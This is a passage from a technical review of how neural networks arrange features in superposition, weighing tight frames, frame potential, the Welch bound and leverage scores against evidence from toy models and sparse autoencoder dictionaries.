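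In larger models, the arrangement of features can change late in training. Elhage and colleagues tracked every D_i in a uniform model whose features all ended up in digons. The D_i of some features jumped from one value to another, rather than drifting smoothly towards 1/2, and these features swapped places. The loss dropped at each jump, very slightly at the first and more at the second. A checkpoint saved between two jumps would show a mixture of shapes that the finished model doesn't have, so it can make the arrangement look less tight than it will eventually be.

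### Making one feature sparser

The easiest way to produce non-tight optima is to make the features unequal. Elhage and colleagues took five equally important features in two dimensions, which form a regular pentagon at a density of 0.05, and varied the density of one. The other four moved away from that feature when it was made denser and towards it when it was made sparser.

This deformation is consistent with minimizing the loss, because a rare feature seldom causes or receives interference. The deformed pentagon still has a mirror symmetry, so one eigenvector of F points along the unusual feature and the other is perpendicular to it. But symmetry no longer forces the two eigenvalues to be equal, and in general the best arrangement is not tight.

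The pentagon deformed gradually as one feature became rarer than the others. When that feature's density was about 2.5 times lower than theirs, the model dropped it and arranged the remaining features as two digons, which again form an exact tight frame. The change is abrupt because the loss curves of the two shapes cross at this point.

We can roughly reproduce the threshold. Dropping a rare feature of density q adds about q/3 to the loss, and two digons at a density of 0.05 add about 0.0017. This total equals the loss of Chen and colleagues' regular pentagon, undeformed and including inputs with two or three active features, at q ≈ 0.017. That is a factor of about 3 below the density of the other features. The agreement with the observed factor of 2.5 is reasonable for a calculation that doesn't adjust the pentagon's shape, lengths or biases.

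Elhage and colleagues describe the same general behaviour when features vary in importance: the shape deforms smoothly until it snaps into another.

### Correlated features

In several experiments with correlated features, the model still learned a tight frame, and the correlations determined which one. Elhage and colleagues created correlated sets by making all the features in a set active on the same inputs, with independent values. With two sets of two features in a plane, the model placed the members of each set at right angles. With two sets of ten features in ten dimensions, each set formed a nearly orthogonal basis.

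Two orthonormal bases together form a unit-norm tight frame at any relative angle, as in the earlier example in the plane. The frame potential is equally low however the features are assigned to the frame's vectors. Correlations between features determine the assignment, because features that are active together cause no error if their vectors are perpendicular.

Anticorrelated features led to the opposite arrangement. Elhage and colleagues allowed only one feature in each set to be active at a time, and the model stored the two features in each set as a digon. A digon usually causes errors when both of its features are active, but that never happens here. If the two digons are perpendicular, there is also no error when one feature from each set is active.

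The model can't always make correlated features perpendicular. With three correlated pairs in a plane, it placed the features in a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. This arrangement is a tight frame even if the angle within each pair differs from the angle between neighboring pairs, as long as a 120-degree rotation carries each pair to the next.

At higher densities, the two vectors of a pair can merge into one direction. The model then stores the pair's principal component, (a + b)/√2, and ignores the difference between the two features. Elhage and colleagues found that this happened to one pair at a time:

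| Density | Arrangement of three correlated pairs |
|---|---|
| Up to about 0.05 | No pair has merged |
| About 0.05 to 0.15 | One pair has merged |
| About 0.15 to 0.2 | Two pairs have merged |
| About 0.25 to 0.5 | All three pairs have merged |
| Above about 0.5 | Close to principal component analysis |

In the second and third rows, the pairs are no longer equivalent, so the arrangement loses its rotational symmetry and the vectors need not form a tight frame. The symmetry can return when all three pairs have merged. At the highest densities, the linear solution is a Parseval frame, which is tight but can have vectors of very different lengths. Merging can also be a training failure. Some of the models that should have formed a hexagon with separate vectors merged a pair instead, which Elhage and colleagues attribute to poor optimisation.

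More complicated correlations can change the shape itself, as they did for the circle of 12 features in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. Features arranged in a circle also form a tight frame for the plane if they are evenly spaced and equally long.

Elhage and colleagues also tracked how a model arranged two sets of three correlated features in three dimensions during training. The model first learned an approximately linear solution based on principal components, then went through a series of separate geometric changes, each visible in the loss curve. Different runs took different routes, but many ended in an octahedron in which each digon paired a feature from one set with a feature from the other. The three features within each set were then mutually perpendicular, and all six formed an exact unit-norm tight frame.

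## Does tightness tell us anything when there are thousands of features?

Tightness is weaker evidence about large models than about small ones. When features greatly outnumber dimensions, random directions come close to a tight frame by the usual measures, so a trained model that comes equally close may not have learned any particular arrangement of its features. Tightness also does not guarantee that a decoder can recover the features, because it does not limit how much any two of them can overlap.

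### What random directions score

Take n unit vectors that point in independent random directions in m dimensions. The squared components of a unit vector along m perpendicular axes add up to 1, so by symmetry (w_i·w_j)² averages 1/m for i ≠ j. The squared inner products of feature i with all the features, including itself, therefore add up to about 1 + (n − 1)/m, which gives

D_i ≈ m/(n + m − 1) and Σ D_i ≈ nm/(n + m − 1).

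The maximum of the sum is m, so random vectors use a fraction n/(n + m − 1) of the capacity. Their frame potential exceeds the minimum n²/m by the inverse of this factor. For 1,024 vectors the figures are:

| Dimensions m | Share of capacity used | Largest eigenvalue of F divided by smallest |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 1.7 |
| 64 | 94% | 2.8 |
| 128 | 89% | 4.4 |
| 256 | 80% | 9 |
| 512 | 67% | 34 |

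The last column is an estimate from the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result about the eigenvalues of large random matrices. The ratio would be 1 in a tight frame. Random vectors in 16 dimensions use nearly all the capacity even though they cover some directions about 65 per cent more than others, so a total close to m is weak evidence of tightness.

The sweep of 3,200 runs by Ivanov and colleagues also used 1,024 features, and the totals were close to m throughout. At m = 512 this is informative, because random vectors would reach at most 67 per cent of m. At m = 16, whether it is informative depends on how many features the model stores. Columns close to zero have a D_i close to zero, so the total should be compared with that of r random vectors, where r is the number of stored features. If the model stores all 1,024, the baseline is 98.6 per cent, so a total close to m is not very informative.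 If it stores 32 of them as sixteen digons, the baseline is only 68 per cent.

The number of stored features per dimension therefore matters more than n. For digons, pentagons and square antiprisms, which store between 2 and 2.7 features per dimension, random vectors would use roughly 70 per cent of the capacity. Near-saturation is real evidence of structure in these cases, but not at twenty or fifty features per dimension.

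### Cross-talk and uneven leverage

A second common test compares a model's average interference with the Welch bound. Borobia and colleagues show that random directions also pass this test with the best linear decoder. The explanation involves the capacity theorem's leverage scores, τ_i = w_iᵀF⁻¹w_i, which sum to m and measure how well that decoder recovers each feature.

Suppose a decoder reads feature i with a vector g, scaled so that g·w_i = 1. Its cross-talk is the sum of (g·w_j)² over the other features, which equals gᵀFg − 1. The best choice is g = F⁻¹w_i/τ_i, and the remaining cross-talk is 1/τ_i − 1. Adding this up over the features and dividing by the lowest total that the Welch bound allows gives the ratio

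R = m/(n(n − m)) × (Σ 1/τ_i − n).

With the sum of the τ_i fixed at m, R is smallest when they are all equal to m/n, and its value is then exactly 1. The excess comes entirely from uneven leverage:

Σ 1/τ_i − n²/m = Σ (τ_i − m/n)² / ((m/n)²τ_i).

For the triangle with a perpendicular digon, the leverages are 2/3 for three features and 1/2 for two, so R is 1.05.

Unit-norm tight frames have equal leverages, but so do many other arrangements. Stretching the hidden space along one axis changes F but not the leverages τ_i, because the decoder can undo the stretch. The square antiprism, for example, has R = 1 at any height but is tight at only one height. R = 1 is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a unit-norm tight frame.

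Borobia and colleagues generated seven random codes with between 4.5 and 85 features per dimension, and the ratio R was at most 1.0005. At 16 features per dimension, R was about 1.0001, even though the largest eigenvalue of such a code is about 2.8 times the smallest. We should therefore expect a ratio near 1 even from an untrained code.

The toy autoencoder's tied weights make it read each feature along that feature's own direction, which is not the best linear decoder. For random unit vectors, the average squared overlap is (n − 1)/(n − m) times the Welch bound. This factor is about 2 at two features per dimension and 1.07 at sixteen, and Borobia and colleagues measured 1.999 and 1.066 in 128 dimensions. Tightness therefore helps when the weights are tied, but only while there are not too many features per dimension.

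Gradient descent can find tight frames at this scale when it is optimising for them. In 36 runs with up to 1,024 unit vectors in 64 dimensions, Borobia and colleagues minimised the cross-talk of the tied readout, which amounts to minimising the frame potential. Every run reached the frame potential's lower bound to four decimal places, as expected from the theorem about local minima. Other runs, which minimised a smoothed version of the largest overlap, stopped at about three times the Welch bound. Reaching that bound would have required equiangular tight frames, which may not exist for those sizes.

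### Released dictionaries

The same ratio can be calculated for matrices from real language models. Borobia and colleagues took 40 of them. Twenty-four are decoders of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a language model's activations as sparse combinations of many learned directions. The other 16 come from the feed-forward layers of one model, LFM2.5-350M, where they write the neurons' outputs back into the model's main activations. (Parts of the paper call all 40 sparse autoencoders, but its own table of results shows the split.)

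They scaled every column to length 1 and found that all 40 matrices had more cross-talk than a random code of the same shape, with R ranging from 1.0055 to 1.2018. The leverages were also less equal, with a standard deviation of 9 to 47 per cent of their mean, compared with at most 2 per cent for the random codes. None of the 40 matrices is a unit-norm tight frame.

Two sets of dictionaries released by the AI research group EleutherAI can be used to test whether fitting a sparse autoencoder produces uneven leverage whatever the data. One set was trained on the language model SmolLM2-135M and the other on a copy with random weights, using the same recipe, data and ten layers. R was between 1.0038 and 1.0065 for the random copy and between 1.0105 and 1.1351 for the trained model, so most of the excess over 1 reflects what the language model learned. At layer 3, though, the excess was only 1.05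 per cent for the trained model against 0.45 per cent for the random copy, so the fitting may account for nearly half of it there. Borobia and colleagues knew of no other such pair.

When a feature has low leverage, the other directions can reproduce w_i with small coefficients, whose squares add up to τ_i/(1 − τ_i). Other features can then be mistaken for it if enough of them are active. Borobia and colleagues use this to calculate a number of active features at which no linear threshold can reliably detect at least one feature in the dictionary. For all 40 matrices, that number is lower than for their random controls, by between 4 and 40 active features. The guarantee concerns the worst combination of features, so the number doesn't measure how often detection fails in practice.

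The result is little evidence against tight frames in the uniform toy model, because that model's features are independent and equally common by construction, while features of language are neither. The paper also acknowledges a problem with the measurement. A dictionary may contain directions that its encoder never uses, and these alter the leverage of all the others.

### Squared errors and fourth powers

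Borobia and colleagues also trained their own networks on a task similar to the toy autoencoder's. Unlike the toy autoencoder, the network has its ReLU in the hidden layer, separate weights for encoding and decoding, and no bias, so it computes W_out ReLU(W_in x). Its inputs are sparse values between −1 and 1, and it must output ReLU(x_i) for every feature instead of reproducing x_i. The main runs used twice as many features as hidden neurons.

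They compared training on squared errors (L²) with training on the fourth power of the errors (L⁴). The "frontier" in this table is the number of active features below which a linear threshold on the hidden values before the ReLU can always tell whether any given feature is active.

| Hidden neurons | R, L² | R, L⁴ | R, random code | Frontier, L⁴ | Frontier, random code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
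| 50 | 18.6 | 1.0006 | 1.019 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 25.0 | 1.0003 | 1.010 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| 200 | 29.9 | 1.0002 | 1.005 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| 400 | 32.3 | 1.0001 | 1.003 | 10.5 | 8.9 |

L² training gave some features almost a whole dimension and others almost none, with leverages from 0.009 to 0.994 in the smallest networks. Its frontier stayed close to 1, so two active features were already too many. The ReLU had little effect in these networks. On test inputs with features equal to 0 or 1, it set less than 5 per cent of the hidden values to zero, and the network's decisions matched a linear readout's 99 per cent of the time.

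The exponent could matter so much because it changes how one large error compares with many small ones. Suppose ignoring a feature of value 1 produces a single error of 1, while storing it produces errors of 0.1 on a hundred other outputs. The squared errors add up to 1 in both cases, but the fourth powers add up to 1 for the ignored feature and 0.01 for the interference. L⁴ training therefore strongly favors storing every feature and spreading the overlaps.

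The toy autoencoder does not need the fourth power, because the ReLU and bias at its output already remove small interference. So the failure of L² training here is not evidence that the autoencoder fails to form tight frames, even though it also uses squared errors.

Random codes are a more relevant comparison. Relative to them, L⁴ training improved R by less than 2 per cent but raised the frontier by 18 to 42 per cent, so most of the gain doesn't show up in average cross-talk. When Borobia and colleagues froze a random encoder and trained only the decoder, the frontier stayed near its untrained value (4.1 for 100 neurons), so the improvement came from moving the feature directions. The relative improvement shrank as the networks grew, from 42 per cent at 50 neurons to 18 per cent at 400.

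### The toy autoencoder with 10,000 features

The closest large experiment on the toy autoencoder itself is in *Emergent phases of superposition*. The model has tied weights and 10,000 equally important, equally common features, of which 50 are active on an average input, with values between 0 and 2. When the number of hidden dimensions, m, is small, the model stores only some of the features. Lengths and biases are nearly equal within each group, stored and dropped. As m grows, the stored group expands until, at a critical width, it includes every feature and all the lengths become nearly equal.

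Near-equal lengths alone don't make a frame tight, and the paper's theory assumes tightness instead of testing for it. The theory writes the output for a stored feature of length s as

ReLU(s²(x_i + η_i) + b)

and treats the interference η_i as a Gaussian random variable with mean zero. For r stored features, its variance is the number of active ones, times the mean square of an active value, times (r − m)/(m(r − 1)). This last factor is the mean-square Welch bound, which only tight frames attain. Choosing s, b and r to minimise the resulting loss gives predictions close to the trained models' losses and numbers of stored features.

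That agreement doesn't show that the trained models are tight. Random directions have a mean-square overlap of 1/m, which is larger than the tight-frame value by a factor of (r − 1)/(r − m). For r = 10,000 stored features in m = 500 dimensions, the difference is 5 per cent, so a theory that assumed random directions would make almost the same predictions. The factor could be larger well below the critical width, but most of the loss there comes from dropped features and depends little on how the model arranges the stored ones.

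The frame potential describes the loss best in large, crowded models, where the Gaussian approximation holds. In small models, positive overlaps cause more loss than negative ones, but the frame potential doesn't depend on their sign. When many small overlaps of both signs contribute to each output, their sum is about equally likely to fall above or below its mean, and the bias can absorb the mean. The loss then depends only on each feature's total squared overlap, and when all features have equal length, these totals add up to the frame potential apart from a constant. A tight frame also has the least advantage over random directions in these large models.

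The critical width can also be estimated from the theory. Dropping a feature adds the same loss at any width m, while the interference from storing it falls roughly as 1/m. If an input has E active features on average, the two are comparable at a width of about E ln(n/E), up to a constant factor. The sparsest runs of Ivanov and colleagues had about ten active features out of 1,024, for which the formula gives a width of about 47. If the constant is near 1, most of those runs stored every feature, and the random baselines in the first table apply to them directly.

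### When individual overlaps stop mattering

Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, found a similar pattern with a separate encoder and decoder. Their model is ReLU(W_out W_in x + b), with up to 8,192 equally common features. In a trained model with 512 features, the diagonal entries of M = W_out W_in were all close to 1.29 and the biases close to −0.18, while the off-diagonal entries looked like noise. As the models grew, the total squared interference also became nearly equal across outputs.

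To check whether the interference was close to Gaussian, they calculated

Λ = max_i Σ_{j≠i} |M_ij|³ / (Σ_{j≠i} M_ij²)^{3/2}.

If a single overlap dominates some output, Λ is close to 1, as it would be for digons. If all n − 1 overlaps have equal size, Λ is 1/√(n − 1), or about 0.01 for 8,192 features. Λ fell towards zero as the models grew, at every density and ratio of dimensions to features tested, so trained models at these sizes don't consist of digons or other small blocks.

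This is consistent with the shapes in smaller models. Cowsik and colleagues kept the density and the ratio of dimensions to features fixed while increasing n, so the number of active features grew too. A model that stores 60 features at a density of 0.05 has a mean of only three active features per input, too few for the interference to average out.

When the interference is Gaussian, the loss depends only on the diagonal value, the bias and the variance of the interference. Cowsik and colleagues prove a lower bound on that variance, similar to the Welch bound, and construct a matrix that reaches it in the limit of many features. This matrix has the same loss as trained weights, although its entries form a pattern like a Persian rug and the trained weights look like noise.

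A matrix M with equal diagonal entries reaches the bound exactly when it is a multiple of the Gram matrix of a unit-norm tight frame. The encoder doesn't have to be tight, because M stays the same if we multiply W_in by any invertible matrix and W_out by its inverse. Random encoders also come very close to the bound if the decoder is the best linear one (see the values of R above). Matching the Persian rug's loss is therefore good evidence that a model is near the optimum, but no evidence that it learned a special geometry.

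Unequal frequencies move the feature vectors further from an equal-norm frame. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used up to 10,240 features, some much more common than others, and added a training term that pushed all the vectors' lengths towards 1. The loss then fell roughly as 1/m for a wide range of frequency distributions. The more common features tended to have vectors longer than 1, and the mean-square overlap of these vectors followed the Welch bound. This group contained about m²/2 features, or all n features if m²/2 exceeded n.

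The figure m²/2 is suggestive because it is close to m(m + 1)/2, the maximum number of vectors in an equiangular tight frame. This limit holds because the matrices w_iw_iᵀ of such a frame are linearly independent, and the space of symmetric m-by-m matrices has only m(m + 1)/2 dimensions. For 10,000 features, m would have to be at least 141. But Liu and colleagues note that exactly equal angles are not optimal when frequencies differ, since important features may benefit from smaller overlaps. An average overlap near the Welch bound can't show whether the features form a tight frame either, because random directions have nearly the same average. Nor can the 1/m law, because random and tight arrangements both have mean-square overlaps close to 1/m.

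### Which features can a decoder recover?

Tightness does not even guarantee that a decoder can distinguish the features. The earlier example of two coinciding bases extends to any number of copies. If W consists of c copies of the m coordinate vectors, then F = c·I and R = 1, yet no decoder can tell apart the c features that share a direction.

The repeated basis lacks low coherence. The coherence μ of a set of unit vectors is the largest |w_i·w_j| between two of them, and here it is 1. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that near-tightness and low coherence together are enough to identify which on/off features are active. If the features are active at random, identification succeeds with high probability for up to about m/log n active features. The theorem also bounds the largest error of any output.

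A rough calculation shows what each condition contributes. Suppose k features are active on average, so that p = k/n. The interference on output i has a variance of at most p Σ_j (w_i·w_j)² = p w_iᵀFw_i, which for a unit-norm tight frame is k/m. By Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent variables, the probability that the interference differs from its mean by more than t is at most

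2 exp( −t² / (2k/m + 2μt/3) ).

For all n outputs to stay within some fixed t at once, the exponent has to be larger than about ln n, which requires both k/m and μ to be small compared with 1/ln n. Tightness controls k/m by preventing the features from crowding into a few directions. A small coherence μ is also needed so that no single feature causes a large error on its own. The repeated basis has the same variance as any other tight frame, but its interference comes in steps of size 1.

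Near-tightness is enough because this calculation uses only the largest eigenvalue of F, and a value moderately above that of a tight frame changes the result by a constant factor. Random directions therefore work too. Borobia and colleagues tested 1,048,576 random directions in 1,024 dimensions. They switched features on at random and counted a feature as active if its readout exceeded one half. With eight active features, this identified exactly the right set in at least 95 per cent of trials.

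The requirements are stricter if the decoder must succeed for every possible set of active features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that random Gaussian directions allow this for sets of up to about √(m/log n) features, compared with the √m given earlier for equiangular tight frames. Equiangular tight frames therefore allow more active features by a factor of √(log n), or about 3 for 10,000 features, ignoring constants. A better decoder could increase the number much more. Shi and colleagues note that to recover every combination, a single linear map needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of active features, while sparse optimisation needs a width linear in that number, up to a logarithmic factor.

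Low coherence is also what matters in the loss bounds of Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner. They replace the ReLU with an odd power, t^a. When a is greater than 1, the power reduces small interference far more than the signal. Cubing, for example, turns an overlap of 0.1 into 0.001 and leaves a signal of 1 unchanged.

For n > m^a and large enough m, the greatest possible reduction in loss, compared with W = 0, is provably at most a constant times p·m^a and at least a constant times the smaller of p·m^a and m·p^(1/a). These bounds agree up to a constant factor for densities below about m^(−a). Without superposition, the reduction is only of order p·m. For very sparse features, a cubic activation therefore makes m dimensions about as useful as m³ would be without superposition. In simulations with 6,000 features in 10 and 15 dimensions, the loss followed this prediction at low density, but the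 results at higher densities were ambiguous.

The proof of the lower bound uses m^a unit vectors whose overlaps are all at most a constant times 1/√m. Random directions have some overlaps that are slightly too large, so Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner construct the vectors with finite fields. Overlaps this small keep the frame potential within a constant factor of its minimum, but the vectors don't have to form a tight frame. The repeated basis has the minimum frame potential but would not work in this proof, because copies of the same vector have an overlap of 1, which stays 1 when raised to any power.
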